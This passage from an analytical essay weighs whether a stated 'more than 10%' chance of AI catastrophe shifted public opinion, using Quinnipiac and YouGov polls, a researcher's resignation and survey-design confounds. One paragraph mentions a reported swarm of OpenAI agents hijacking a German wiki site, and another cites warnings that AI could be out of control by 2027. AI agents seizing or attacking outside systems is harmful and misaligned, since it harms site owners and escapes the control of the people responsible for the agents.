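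Three weeks later, on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported what American adults thought:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
| Effect of AI on their day-to-day lives | 53% more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
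| Requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none |

Answers to the question on day-to-day lives had changed little since an earlier poll on 30 March. This is only weak evidence that the warnings had no effect, because a person can expect AI to help with everyday tasks for years and still fear that it will kill everyone afterwards. The question about human survival is more relevant, but a single result of 73% can't show whether concern had risen. It also asked only whether AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, which people can agree with even if they think the threat is unlikely.

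YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after a week of warnings about AI. Growing worry would fit the idea that stated probabilities of catastrophe alarm people, but a poll can't separate their effect from that of other news.

Hubinger wrote his post in support of Coxon, so most people who saw the number had probably also heard that a researcher had quit his job over the danger. Coxon gave dates but no probability. He said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. A reader who became more worried may have been responding to the resignation, the dates or the 10%.

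AI systems had also been causing trouble. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) mentions a Reuters report from the previous weekend about a swarm of OpenAI agents that had hijacked a German wiki site, and the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. News that AI agents have attacked a company may persuade people who are unmoved by forecasts. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. When the head of an AI company asks for a slowdown, some people will conclude that regulation is sensible, whatever they think the chance of extinction is.

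If a survey was already under way when the news broke, researchers can sometimes get around this by comparing people interviewed on 7 and 8 September with those interviewed on 10 and 11 September. This would rule out slow trends and anything that happened before 7 September as explanations, but it would not separate the effect of Hubinger's number from that of Coxon's resignation, because both spread on the same day. Asking people whether they had heard the 10% figure wouldn't work either, since those who had are likely to follow AI news and to have held stronger views already.

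Even a clean estimate of how "more than 10%" affected public opinion would not show how a low figure affects it. That number may not have seemed high to the public, since the median American in the AI Impacts polls already gave 11% before reading anything. If Hubinger's number shocked people, the reason may have been who said it. An employee who says that his own industry might kill everyone seems to be speaking against his interests, although the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public.

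People would distrust a low figure from inside the industry for a different reason. Three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Coxon had just told them that executives tone down their fears in public. An estimate of 0.1% might reassure many people if it came from an independent forecaster, but might reassure nobody if it came from an executive.

Support for safety standards is already at 86%, which would also leave little room for another alarming figure to raise it, though a reassuring one could still lower it. And if people support regulation whenever they think the probability of catastrophe is above some threshold, such as 1%, only a figure below that threshold would change the mind of someone who already believes the probability is 10%.

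Low figures also spread less easily. A researcher who resigns over a 10% risk makes headlines around the world, but a 0.1% risk prompts no such resignations. An experiment that has everyone read the low figure measures its effect on people who see it. Outside the laboratory, most people may never see it, and those who do will often find it in an article that also quotes someone like Hubinger.
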